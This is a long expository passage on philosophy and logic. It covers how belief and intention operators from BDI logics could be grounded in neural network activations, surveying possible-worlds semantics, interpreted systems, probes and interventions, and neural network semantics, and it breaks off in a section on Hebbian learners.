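# Grounding belief and intention operators in the activations of neural networks

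## Belief and intention operators, and what can be read from a neural network

Logicians describe what an agent believes and intends by putting a symbol in front of a sentence. If p stands for "the door is open", B p means the agent believes the door is open, and I p means the agent intends the door to be open. B is a belief operator and I is an intention operator. A formal logic that has both, along with an operator for desires or goals, is called a BDI logic, after belief, desire and intention. The idea behind these logics comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's book about how people plan, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Computer scientists then turned the idea into formal systems, mostly to specify software.

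The Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI program, was first used to detect faults on NASA's Space Shuttle, as Creel notes in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2005). Engineers of such a program store its beliefs in one data structure, its goals in another and its adopted plans in a third. Checking whether B p is true of the program therefore only requires looking in the first data structure.

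A trained neural network has no such structures. Its designers choose how many layers it has and how they connect, training sets the numbers inside it, and none of those numbers has a label such as "goal". For B p or I p to be true of a network because of its internal activity, somebody has to specify which activity makes it true and why. That takes some knowledge of what the operators mean in the logics and of what researchers can measure inside a network, two subjects with little common history.

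### Possible worlds and the axioms for belief

Take a robot in a corridor. In front of it is a door, open or shut, and in the room beyond is a lamp, on or off. That makes four possible worlds. The robot's camera has registered a shut door, and the robot has no information about the lamp. Two of the four worlds are compatible with what it believes: door shut and lamp on, door shut and lamp off. An accessibility relation, here R, links the robot's actual world to exactly those two. The truth condition for belief is then short:

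B p is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world u such that w R u.

"The door is shut" holds in both accessible worlds, so the robot believes it. "The lamp is on" holds in only one, so the robot believes neither that the lamp is on nor that it is off. Suppose the camera is faulty and the door is open. Then the actual world is not among the accessible ones, and the robot still believes, falsely, that the door is shut.

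The usual axioms for belief are called KD45. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a handbook chapter on logics of belief, desire and intention, pairs axioms D, 4 and 5 with conditions on the accessibility relation, while K holds for any such relation.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | (B p ∧ B(p → q)) → B q | The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by an implication it also believes | None |
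| D | B p → ¬B ¬p | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation | Serial: every world has at least one accessible world |
| 4 | B p → B B p | If the agent believes something, it believes that it does | Transitive: a world two steps away is also one step away |
| 5 | ¬B p → B ¬B p | If the agent does not believe something, it believes that it does not | Euclidean: two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other |

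The robot satisfies all four if the same two worlds are accessible from each of its two accessible worlds. In both of them, the robot then believes the door is shut and has no view on the lamp. So in the actual world it believes that it believes the door is shut, and believes that it has no view on the lamp. The list does not include B p → p, an axiom from logics of knowledge that would make every belief true.

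Together with the rule that the agent believes every logically valid sentence, K makes the agent believe all the consequences of its beliefs, including ones that nobody could work out in a lifetime. This is the problem of logical omniscience. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, admit that their logic has the problem. They mention a partial cure, giving up both K and the rule about valid sentences in favour of a weaker semantics, but keep the standard version.

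### Bratman's account of intention

Bratman held that intention is a third kind of state alongside belief and desire, whereas many earlier philosophers thought it was some combination of the two. Desires and intentions both move an agent towards action, but a desire can only influence conduct, while an intention controls it.

Bratman gave intentions three roles: they pose problems for further planning, rule out incompatible options, and persist. Suppose the robot adopts a plan to deliver a parcel to the room behind the door by noon. The plan is sketchy at first, so the robot now has to work out how to get the door open. Each solution, such as fetching someone with a key, can pose further problems. The robot should also no longer consider recharging at the far end of the building at noon, however low its battery. Because the plan persists, the robot does not reconsider the delivery every time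 it passes a charging socket.

Intentions persist because an agent with limited time cannot work out the best course of action afresh at every moment, so it settles some matters early and keeps them settled. Meyer and colleagues write that, on Bratman's account, an agent drops an intention when it has achieved the thing intended, believes the thing impossible, or has abandoned another intention that this one served. They add that intentions do not rule out every option that clashes with the agent's present beliefs and intentions. Some of these options are still admissible because adopting them would change the belief that causes the clash. For example, if the robot believes it will take the lift, that belief conflicts with a new plan to take the ramp, but the robot loses the belief once it adopts the plan.

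These roles are norms as well as descriptions. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, presents them as demands of practical rationality that are also part of what it is to have a plan. An agent needs a special reason to give up a plan, must fill it in when the time comes, and must be able to carry out all its plans together if its beliefs are true. An agent that lapses once is presumably irrational but still has a plan. It is harder to say how many lapses would leave it without one, and Bratman gave no formal semantics that would settle this.

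### Cohen and Levesque: a goal that persists

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out conditions under which an agent may drop its goals. They offered the result both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. They built intention from belief, goal, time and action rather than giving it a separate operator, which is a little surprising because Bratman had firmly rejected reducing intention to belief and desire.

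In Cohen and Levesque's semantics, each possible world is a single timeline of events that extends into the past and the future. The accessibility relation for belief satisfies KD45. A second relation picks out the worlds that the agent has chosen, and G p is true when p holds in all of them. The chosen worlds must be a subset of the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs, a condition they named realism. This has the odd result that B p implies G p. An agent who believes that the sun will rise therefore has the sunrise as a goal, but only in the weak sense that the sun rises in every world the agent has chosen.

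The definitions then come in a cascade. Write ◇p for "p is true now or at some later time", □p for "p is true from now on", and LATER p for "p is false now but will be true". In Creel's restatement, an achievement goal is

A-GOAL p = G(LATER p) ∧ B ¬p.

The agent has chosen futures in which p comes about, and believes that p is not the case yet. A persistent goal adds a clause about how the goal may end:

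P-GOAL p = A-GOAL p ∧ BEFORE(B p ∨ B □¬p, ¬G(LATER p)).

BEFORE(q, r) means that if r ever comes true, q comes true first. So before the agent can drop the goal, it must come to believe either that p is achieved or that p will never be true. A robot with a persistent goal of having the door open may drop the goal when it sees that the door is open, or when it concludes that the door is welded shut, but not because it has lost interest. Rao and Georgeff call this agent fanatically committed. Cohen and Levesque also defined a relativized version, in which the truth of some further condition also releases the agent. If the robot wants the door open only to deliver a parcel, it may drop the goal when a person comes out and takes the parcel, even though the door is still shut.

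Intention is a persistent goal with a condition on how the agent expects to reach it. In the simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give,

I p = P-GOAL p ∧ B ◇(the agent performs some action after which p is true).

The second half distinguishes intending that the door be open from having a persistent goal that it open by any means. Cohen and Levesque's two original definitions are more careful. To intend an action a is to have a persistent goal of having done a immediately after believing that one was about to do it. To intend a state of affairs p is to have a persistent goal that some sequence of one's own actions bring about p, where just beforehand one believed that some such sequence would work and accepted that the one carried out might. The extra wording excludes accidents. If the robot accidentally rolls backwards into the door and pushes it open, it has not done what it intended,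 even though its own action opened the door.

The definition handles side effects fairly well, whereas many simpler logics fail on them. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that the filling will hurt, does not thereby intend to be in pain. The G operator alone would wrongly count the pain as intended, because the patient's chosen futures are all compatible with the patient's beliefs and so all contain the pain. The definition can avoid this result because it also requires persistence. The patient may already be in pain, in which case pain is not still to be achieved, or may stop choosing futures that contain pain after hearing of a good anaesthetic. Creel reports that the solution works in many cases and that Cohen and Levesque conceded it was imperfect.

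Cohen and Levesque proved that if an agent has a persistent goal that p, is always right in its beliefs about p, and never comes to believe that p is impossible before dropping the goal, then p eventually becomes true. They assumed that no agent keeps such a goal forever, so the agent eventually drops it. It does so only after coming to believe that p is either true or impossible. The conditions rule out the second belief, so the agent believes that p is true, and it is right. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected with the example of an agent whose persistent goal is that Helmut Kohl, then a German politician, be on top of Mount Everest. If the other conditions hold, the theorem implies that Kohl will get there even if nobody tries to make it happen. Singh blamed several things, including the assumption that no agent keeps a persistent goal forever. Creel accepted the criticism and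 replaced that assumption with a more limited set of assumptions.

Singh's example also matters for any attempt to find persistent goals inside a machine, because the BEFORE clause is about the future. Two agents could be in exactly the same state now, yet only one of them might have a persistent goal, depending on what each does later. Relatedly, Creel notes that an agent need not be aware that the BEFORE clause holds of it, and so can be mistaken about its own commitments.

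### Rao and Georgeff: three relations over branching futures

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, made intention a primitive operator, like belief and goal. Their possible worlds are trees, each with one past and a future that branches wherever the agent can choose what to do. This separates what the agent does not know from what it can choose, a distinction that a set of timelines does not capture. If the robot does not know whether the lamp is on, there are two belief-accessible worlds. If it can either push the door or go and recharge, each of those worlds has two branches. Rao and Georgeff compare this structure to a decision tree, in which chance nodes correspond to different worlds and decision nodes to branches within a world.

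At each moment, three accessibility relations, one each for belief, goals and intentions, link the agent's situation to sets of such trees. B p is true at a time if p is true at that time in every belief-accessible tree, and G p and I p are defined in the same way over the goal-accessible and intention-accessible trees. Belief satisfies KD45. Goals and intentions satisfy only K and D, so they must be consistent and closed under implication.

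Every belief-accessible tree must have a goal-accessible sub-tree, which is the same tree with some branches removed, and every goal-accessible tree must have an intention-accessible sub-tree. The robot believes it can push the door or recharge, wants the futures in which the parcel arrives, and commits itself to the branch that starts with a push. When p is only a claim that some option exists, the first condition gives the axiom that G p implies B p, and the second gives the axiom that I p implies G p. An agent that intends to have the door open must therefore believe that this is possible, but it need not believe that it will happen, since the actual future may follow another branch.

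Rao and Georgeff's implication runs in nearly the opposite direction from Cohen and Levesque's, in which belief implies goal. Rao and Georgeff require every belief-accessible tree to have a matching goal-accessible one, but they allow extra goal-accessible trees that match no belief-accessible tree. If the sun fails to rise in one of the extra trees, the agent can believe that it will rise without having the sunrise as a goal. Similarly, the agent can believe that a filling will hurt without having the pain as a goal, if there is an extra tree in which fillings do not hurt. This avoids the unwanted goals, but it is not obvious what such a tree corresponds to in the mind of someone who is certain that fillings hurt.

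Several further axioms constrain intentions. An agent that intends a single basic action attempts it, though the attempt may fail. The semantics has separate labels for successful and failed attempts. If an agent intends something, it believes that it intends it. An agent eventually drops each of its intentions.

Rao and Georgeff put the persistence of intentions into separate axioms, one for each type of agent, rather than into the meaning of intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent keeps it until it believes either that it has succeeded or that success is no longer possible. An open-minded agent keeps it only while the thing intended remains one of its goals. An agent can also combine types, for example by being open-minded about ends but never reconsidering the means once it has chosen them. Rao and Georgeff proved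 that each type, under suitable conditions, comes to believe that it has achieved what it intended. However, the proofs never use the axiom linking intention to action, so the result holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. Rao and Georgeff pointed out this weakness themselves, and it is much like the one Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theorems. A later theorem fixes it by assuming that the agent does only what it intends and keeps its relevant beliefs while doing so.

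### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on some task, and afterwards the weights stay fixed. The numbers that pass between units, called activations, are different for every input. If anything in the network corresponds to the robot's current belief about the door, rather than its general ability to form beliefs about doors, the activations are the natural place to look for it.

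A language model is a network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(token n | token 1, token 2, …, token n−1).

The software produces text by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the end and running the network on the longer sequence. Inside the network, each token has a vector, or list of numbers, at every layer. A mechanism called attention updates each vector with information from other tokens, so the vector for "it" can reflect which noun "it" refers to. From one token to the next, an ordinary language model carries forward only the text and the activations it has already computed for that text, with no separate store for plans.

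*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses a grammatical example to explain the two main ways researchers find out what activations correspond to. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Does the model keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural?

One way to find out is with a probe. The researcher collects many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, runs the model on them, and records the activations at one layer. Then the researcher trains a small classifier to predict the number of the subject from those activations alone. In the common linear case the classifier computes a score

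s = w · a + b,

where a is the vector of activations, w is a direction that the classifier learns and b is a constant; a score above zero means "plural". If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, then the activations carry information about grammatical number.

But the model may not use that information. A probe can pick up a pattern in the activations that has no effect on the model's output. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations while the model is running and observe how its output changes. They may erase whatever carries the information, add a vector to the activations (steering), or copy in values from a run on a different input (patching). If the model got verb agreement right before the erasure and gets it wrong afterwards, it was relying on what the researchers removed. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lasri and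 colleagues with that result. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, provided that the intervention changed nothing else in the activations.

Presence and use are still not enough for a belief, or for any state that represents something as being so. Millière and Buckner discuss a standard puzzle about a state in a frog's nervous system that occurs when a fly goes past, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state means whatever causes it, then it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. To say that the frog mistook a bee for a fly, we need an account of what the state is supposed to respond to. Many philosophers answer that it is supposed to respond to flies, because evolution kept the state for helping frogs catch them. Training might play the same part for a network, by keeping the internal states that helped it with its task.

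Such a standard lets researchers test for error. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. The researcher applies the probe to that run and finds that it reads "plural". The researcher then shifts the activations until the probe reads "singular", and the model produces the right verb. This is fair evidence that the model had represented the subject wrongly and that this caused the wrong verb. The evidence is not conclusive and concerns only grammar, but few demonstrations of error inside a network are as clear.

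### What a grounded semantics has to supply

A grounded semantics gives truth conditions for an operator in terms of the states of a concrete computational system. Possible-worlds semantics alone does not do this. The robot's accessibility relation was stipulated, and nothing in the logic connects it to the robot's circuits. Creel, citing the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, lists this lack of architectural grounding among the approach's known problems. For a neural network, the missing connection has five parts.

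- The states come first. They might be the activations at one layer and one token, or a pattern across many layers and a whole passage of text. Belief could perhaps be a matter of a single moment. A persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense could not, because its truth depends on what the agent does later.
- Those states need content. An encoding map is a function that assigns logical content to network states, for example "the door is shut" to a certain region of activation space. With no restrictions on the map, one could assign any content to any state, so a grounded semantics also has to say what makes one map the right one.
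- Each operator needs a truth condition stated over the encoded content, and the choice has consequences. Suppose the network encodes p and also encodes "if p then q", but nowhere encodes q. If B q means that q is true in every world compatible with what the network encodes, then the network believes q, and axiom K holds automatically. If B q means that the network encodes q itself, then it does not, and K fails. Contradictory encodings cause worse trouble on the first reading, since no world at all is compatible with them, and so the network would believe everything.
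- Somebody or something has to be the believer. In the logics the operator carries an index for the agent, and each agent has its own accessibility relation. With a language model the candidates include the trained network, one run of it in one conversation, and the persona, meaning the character whose speech the model is producing.
- Lastly, there must be a way to be wrong. B p has to be capable of being true while p is false, as with the robot and its faulty camera, and I p of being true while the attempt fails. If the encoding map gives each state whatever content makes it correct, nothing the network does will ever count as a mistake.

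## The view that an operator reports the information a state carries

Computer scientists developed the oldest grounded semantics in the 1980s to prove things about robots and computer networks that stored no sentences. In this semantics, a state means whatever has to be true of the world for the machine to be in that state. If a robot's register holds a 1 only when the door is shut, the 1 carries the information that the door is shut, even though the robot's memory doesn't contain the sentence "the door is shut".

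### Situated automata and interpreted systems

In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) defined knowledge as a correlation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. Other researchers at the time often took "the machine knows p" to mean that the machine stores a formula for p or can derive one. Rosenschein and Kaelbling applied their definition to whole machines and to their parts, down to single gates, and called the approach situated-automata theory.

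The definition starts from a set of possible histories of the machine and its surroundings, namely those that obey the laws of nature and the constraints of the design. Let a be a memory location and v a value it can hold. In *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990), Rosenschein and Kaelbling give the meaning of v at a as a set of history-time pairs:

M_a(v) = {(w, t) : location a has value v at time t in history w}.

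The location carries the information that p if p is true at every pair in that set. One finite value can carry infinitely many facts because it doesn't have to store them separately. If one location carries p and another carries q, the two together carry "p and q", so engineers can design components separately and then combine them.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses reached nearly the same definition by studying processors that exchange messages, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, which first appeared in 1984. The mature version, known as interpreted systems, is in the book *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), which they wrote with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi. Each agent has a local state. A run is a complete history of all the local states and the environment, a point is a run together with a time, and a system is a set of runs. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using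 Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, restate the truth condition, which in words is:

KNOWS p is true at a point if and only if p is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state.

Suppose one processor sends a bit to another, and every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive. After five rounds the sender knows without any acknowledgement that the bit has arrived, because it has arrived by then in every run of the system. If the line can lose messages, the sender may be in the same local state and not know whether the bit has arrived. An agent's knowledge therefore depends on which runs are possible as well as on its own state.

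Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, describe this notion of knowledge as external. The designer uses it to reason about the system from outside. A process cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense.

### Wooldridge's requirement

Wooldridge argued in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000) that any theory of agency needs an interpretation in some concrete computational model before anyone can claim that it expresses properties of real systems. The standard BDI logics do not meet this requirement. Wiebe van der Hoek and Wooldridge objected in 2003 that it is unclear how to derive a BDI logic's accessibility relations from a given program.

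The gap caused practical problems. Designers of languages for communication between programs had defined the message "tell" partly by what the sender believes. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, point out that this makes it impossible to check whether a program uses the message correctly. If an engineer wraps old software so that it can send such messages, no fact determines when that software believes something. Their semantics covers only programs in AgentSpeak, a language whose programs keep explicit beliefs and plans.

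Interpreted systems seem to do better because they are built from ordinary computational notions, local states and runs. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent exactly when its variables have the same values at both. This definition doesn't require a data structure labelled "beliefs", so it is natural to try it on a trained network.

### The definition applied to a network

Give the robot in the corridor a trained network that processes its camera image, and let the robot's local state be the vector of activations at one layer. The lamp is in the next room, out of view. For simplicity, suppose that the layer has only two possible vectors, a and b, and that the system has five possible situations:

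| Situation | Door | Lamp | Camera | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shut | On | Working | a |
| 2 | Shut | Off | Working | a |
| 3 | Open | On | Working | b |
| 4 | Open | Off | Working | b |
| 5 | Open | Off | Stuck on an old picture of a shut door | a |

If we leave out the fifth situation for now and the robot is in situation 1, the only other situation with the same vector is situation 2. The door is shut in both, so the network knows that it is shut. The lamp is on in one and off in the other, so the network does not know whether it is on.

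The relation "has the same vector as" is serial, transitive and Euclidean, because every situation has the same vector as itself, and two situations that share a vector with a third share it with each other. The KD45 axioms are therefore true of the network, and no measurement is needed to show this. They would be equally true of the network before training, or of a thermostat. On this semantics, satisfying the axioms is no evidence that a system has anything like a belief.

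Fagin and colleagues found that some systems satisfy further axioms. They describe a state of knowledge for two robots, Alice and Bob, that obeys all the usual axioms but cannot arise if the robots never forget, send only honest messages, and talk about facts that do not affect the messages. The same state can easily arise if the fact is whether the line between them works. So the full logic of knowledge for a system depends on engineering details such as memory and the reliability of its connections.

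A more serious problem for belief is that the relation links every situation to itself. This makes KNOWS p → p valid, so false belief is impossible. If the theorist puts the fifth situation back, vector a also occurs with an open door, so there is no situation in which the network knows that the door is shut, even when the camera works perfectly. Leaving the fault out of the system preserves this knowledge, but the network does not wrongly believe that the door is shut in either case.

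The usual repair is to order situations by plausibility. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, Friedman and Halpern say that an agent believes p when it knows that p is more plausible than not-p. Under two natural assumptions about how plausibility and knowledge interact, belief then satisfies exactly KD45. Halpern and Moses use a simple version with numerical ranks, where a lower rank means more likely. On this version, the network believes whatever is true in all the lowest-ranked situations with its current vector. Suppose situations 1 to 4 have rank 0 and the broken camera has rank 1. In situation 5, the lowest-ranked situations with the current vector are 1 and 2, so the network wrongly believes that the door is shut.

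This is the right result, but the ranks did not come from the vector. Friedman and Halpern treat plausibility as an estimate that the agent makes and that is part of its own state. For a trained network, that estimate would need grounding too. One could rank situations by how often they occurred in training. The network's beliefs would then depend on its history as well as its present activations. That may be acceptable, but it is a larger claim than that the activation carries the information.

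### When every prompt has its own state

The toy network had two vectors for five situations. In a real network, small changes in the image would usually change the vector a little. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts to a standard language model almost surely give different activation vectors at the last token. A function is injective if different inputs never share an output.

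The proof considers two prompts s and s′ and a measure of how far apart their vectors are under parameters θ, that is, the weights and other numbers that training adjusts:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

where r is the vector at the last token. The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. The operations inside the model are smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), and so is h. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume, as a curve drawn on a page has no area. So one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, by having part of the model attend to the first place where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen starting parameters then avoid the collision set with probability one. Each step of training can stretch or bend a region of parameter values,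 but cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any, so training does not create collisions either.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of collision tests on six models and found no collisions. Given every token's vector at a single layer, their algorithm recovers the exact prompt one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until the vector matches. The theorem assumes real-number arithmetic. Actual models round their numbers, which could in principle make two vectors equal, though the tests suggest that this is at least rare.

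Under this definition, if only one prompt produces a given vector, the network knows every fact that the prompt fixes. It knows how many commas the prompt contains and, if the prompt contains a thousand-digit number, it knows that number's prime factors, even if it could never write them down. This is an extreme form of logical omniscience. Moving to another layer does not avoid the problem, because the full set of vectors at any layer also determines the prompt. Looking only at the model's output does not help either, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends it to the model's next-token probabilities.

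Under this definition, the same network knows almost nothing about doors. Someone can type "the door is shut" while the door is open, so the vector for that prompt occurs both when the door is shut and when it is open. If the theorist excludes false prompts from the system, the network does know that the door is shut, but only because the theorist has assumed that people type the truth. A language model so described knows far too much about the text and, without such an assumption, far too little about the world.

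An obvious response is to use coarser states, so that the local state is the group a vector belongs to rather than the exact vector. One such group might be all the vectors that a probe classifies as "plural". The network then no longer knows every detail of the prompt, but what it does know depends on the choice of groups. For any fact p that the prompt fixes, we can sort the vectors into those from prompts where p is true and those from prompts where p is false. Under this grouping, the network knows whether p, along with what follows from that, and nothing else about the prompt. Since every such fact has its own grouping, the definition needs a further reason to prefer one. Arbitrary encoding maps raise the same difficulty.

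Rosenschein and Kaelbling did not have this problem, because they were mostly building machines. In one of their examples, a location holds a validity bit and a whole number n, and when the bit is 1 the pair means that a man named Fred is at least n years old. The designer first declares this meaning. A compiler called Ruler then uses the declaration and a description of the environment to construct a circuit whose values will be true under that meaning. Nobody declared what the states of a trained network mean, and the correlations alone do not determine what the declaration should have been.

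Coarse groups also bring exceptions. If a probe's "plural" group contains vectors from a thousand plural subjects and one singular subject, membership in the group never carries the information that the subject is plural. Rosenschein worked with Michal Irani on an extension that requires high probability instead of certainty, but information then no longer adds up in the same convenient way. Suppose p is 95 per cent likely given the value of one component. A second component may have a value that occurs mostly in the remaining 5 per cent of cases, so that p is unlikely given both. Rosenschein and Irani had the designer assert bounds on the probabilities that hold under partial information about the machine's state, so the extension also relies on a designer.

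### Why the method gives no intention operator

Two robots could have identical camera networks. In one, the vector for a shut door triggers a push. In the other, a security robot, the same vector keeps the motors still. The vector carries the same information about the door in both. What is true in the world whenever a state occurs does not determine what that state is for, and whether a state is an intention to open the door depends partly on what it is for. A later logic of this family, by Wooldridge and Lomuscio (1999), has operators for what is true, what is visible, what the agent perceives and what it knows, all of which concern information.

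Rosenschein and Kaelbling did try to define goals in these terms. They assume one fixed top-level goal, N, which they call Nirvana, and say that a location x has the goal p when it carries the information that p implies N:

GOAL(x, p) = KNOWS(x, p → N).

If the robot's top-level goal is to deliver the parcel, and its state carries the information that the parcel will arrive if the robot opens the door, then opening the door is a goal. The definition also implies that if an agent has q as a goal, and has the information that p would bring q about, then p is a goal too. Planners usually generate subgoals this way.

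As an account of intention, however, the definition counts far too many things as goals. Rosenschein and Kaelbling note that a contradiction always counts as a goal, since a contradiction implies anything. The same reasoning applies to any sentence the agent knows to be false. If the robot knows that its battery is not on fire, it knows that "the battery is on fire" implies N, so under the definition it has a burning battery as a goal. Rosenschein and Kaelbling say they are interested only in non-trivial goals, but they do not give a condition that would exclude the trivial ones.

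The definition also has trouble with choice. In their example, a hungry agent has a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. Opening either drawer would lead to food, so both are goals. They suggest that the agent commits itself to the right drawer when some later part of the machine loses the information that the left one would also lead to food. This is ingenious, but it equates commitment with forgetting. A person can settle on the sandwich while remembering where the apple is, and Bratman's theory was meant to explain such cases.

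The account also needs a source for N. Rosenschein and Kaelbling admit that a goal built permanently into a machine is only a specification, and that attributing it to the agent is somewhat superfluous. An engineer who designs a robot can at least supply that specification. For a trained network, N could be low training error, helping the user, or something nobody had in mind, and each choice gives a different set of goals for the same activations.

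Having the information that one is going to bring p about is not enough for intending p. Suppose a robot scrapes the wall whenever it turns, because one wheel sticks. A vector that always precedes a turn then also carries the information that the robot will scrape the wall, but the robot does not intend to scrape it. Halpern and Moses found a related problem when they tried to write programs that consult such information. Suppose messages always arrive, and the program is "send the bit unless you know that it will eventually be received". If the sender is about to send, it knows that the bit will be received, so it should not send. If it never sends, the bit never arrives, so it should send. No procedure can follow this program. The difficulty arises because the sender's information already includes what it is going to do, which the program was supposed to decide. Halpern and Moses replaced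 the test with a counterfactual one, whether the bit would arrive even if the sender did nothing now.

### Alechina and Logan's alternative

In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, Alechina and Logan argue that interpreted systems are not properly grounded. They say that what an agent knows should depend on its own local state, but the truth condition for knowledge requires checking every global state that contains that local state. The condition also implies that the agent is logically omniscient and has endless knowledge about its own knowledge. Their most telling example is a deterministic system. If an agent's local state occurs in only one global state, and that global state has only one successor, the agent counts as knowing everything about what will happen next, even though determinism gives it no such foresight.

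They propose that the theorist write down a fixed translation from memory values to simple sentences. On this proposal, the agent believes exactly the sentences that the translation gives for its current state. If a location holds the output of a temperature sensor, the value 20 might translate as "it is 20 degrees outside", or all values above 20 might translate as "it is warm". The translation does not depend on the weather, so the proposal can account for the false belief a faulty sensor produces without using an ordering of possibilities. Two sensors that disagree can give the agent contradictory beliefs, and a dead sensor gives it no belief.

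The KD45 axioms no longer hold automatically. Alechina and Logan see this as an advantage, because they think an agent's program should determine which logical principles its beliefs obey. They would treat beliefs as closed under a form of inference only if the program performs that inference, and quickly enough that the delay doesn't matter. A network that encodes "p" and "if p then q" therefore does not believe q until it has inferred q, and a researcher could check whether it has.

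The approach works well for suitable programs. Alechina and Logan describe a vacuum-cleaning agent with explicit lists of beliefs and goals, two rooms to clean, and a battery that runs out after one cleaning. They used automated theorem provers to prove that if the agent starts in the first room with a charged battery, and believes both of these facts, three passes through its program are guaranteed to achieve both goals. The translation is trivial here because the agent believes whatever is on its list of beliefs.

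A trained network has no such list, so a researcher would have to discover the translation, and Alechina and Logan's account does not specify when a proposed translation is correct. It would allow a translation on which vector a means "the door is shut" and equally one on which it means "the lamp is on". The problem is worse for goals, which Alechina and Logan handle with a second translation, from the agent's state to a set of goals. For the vacuum cleaner, a programmer has already separated the beliefs from the goals. In a network, a researcher could apply either translation to the same vector, and the account does not specify what would make the vector a goal that the door be shut rather than a belief that it is.

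## The view that an operator describes how activity spreads through the network

After a network receives the input for a bird, activity can spread until it stops changing. If the neurons for "flies" are then active, the network has in some sense concluded that the bird flies. Neural network semantics turns this idea into a truth condition. A formula denotes a set of neurons, and an operator denotes an operation that maps one such set to another. A belief here depends on what a state leads to next, so it can easily be false, whereas on the information view content depends on what is true of the world whenever the state occurs.

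### Conclusions that new input can overturn

*Nonmonotonic inferences in neural networks* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 1991) compares a network that settles into a stable state to a reasoner who jumps to a conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, because adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Balkenius and Gärdenfors clamp an input pattern α, never letting its neurons fall below their input level. Without the clamp, a network sometimes loses part of its input as it settles. If the clamped network settles into a state that includes the pattern β, then β follows from α by default.

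The example network has four neurons. Pattern α consists of neurons 1 and 2, and neuron 2 excites neuron 3, so from α the network infers the pattern of neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 4 inhibits neuron 3 more strongly than neuron 2 excites it. If the input also includes neuron 4, neuron 3 stays off and the conclusion no longer follows.

Hannes Leitgeb proved theorems about this kind of inference in 2001, using inhibition nets. Every node in such a net is on or off. The connections have no weights. Some excite a node, and others block an exciting connection. The sequel, Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II*, ascribes two kinds of belief to these nets. Let I(φ) be the set of nodes assigned to the sentence φ, and let Cl(S) be the state in which the net settles when its input is S.

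- A net in state s believes φ if and only if I(φ) ⊆ s.
- A net has the standing belief φ ⇒ ψ, "normal φs are ψs", if and only if I(ψ) ⊆ Cl(I(φ)).

A belief of the first kind, such as the belief that the thing in front is a bird, lasts only as long as the activity does. A standing belief is a disposition that depends on how the whole network is wired.

Leitgeb also restricts I. The nodes for a conjunction are the nodes for both its parts, because a pattern for "red and large" should contain the patterns for "red" and "large". If the net believes φ → ψ in every state, I(φ) must contain I(ψ). These rules make momentary beliefs closed under known implication, so axiom K holds without any processing by the net. Standing beliefs are more interesting because they require activity to spread from one pattern to the other. The language cannot express beliefs about the net's own beliefs, so axioms 4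 and 5 do not arise for either kind.

Leitgeb proved a completeness theorem for finite nets without cycles. A consistent set of conditionals φ ⇒ ψ is closed under the six rules below if and only if some such net, under some permitted choice of I, has exactly those conditionals as its standing beliefs.

| Rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | φ ⇒ φ |
| Left equivalence | If φ and ψ are equivalent and φ ⇒ χ, then ψ ⇒ χ |
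| Right weakening | If χ ⇒ φ and φ implies ψ, then χ ⇒ ψ |
| Cautious cut | If φ ∧ ψ ⇒ χ and φ ⇒ ψ, then φ ⇒ χ |
| Cautious monotonicity | If φ ⇒ ψ and φ ⇒ χ, then φ ∧ ψ ⇒ χ |
| Loop | If φ₀ ⇒ φ₁, φ₁ ⇒ φ₂ and so on back to φ₀, then each φ in the loop ⇒ every other |

By cautious monotonicity, learning something already expected never removes a conclusion, though learning something unexpected can. The sequel shows that the Loop rule can fail in nets with cycles, even if they still settle. It also shows that new premises never remove conclusions in nets without inhibition, so inhibition is what makes conclusions defeasible.

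### Clauses for "typically" and "knows"

In *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024) work with weighted networks whose neurons are on or off. They define two operations on a set S of neurons.

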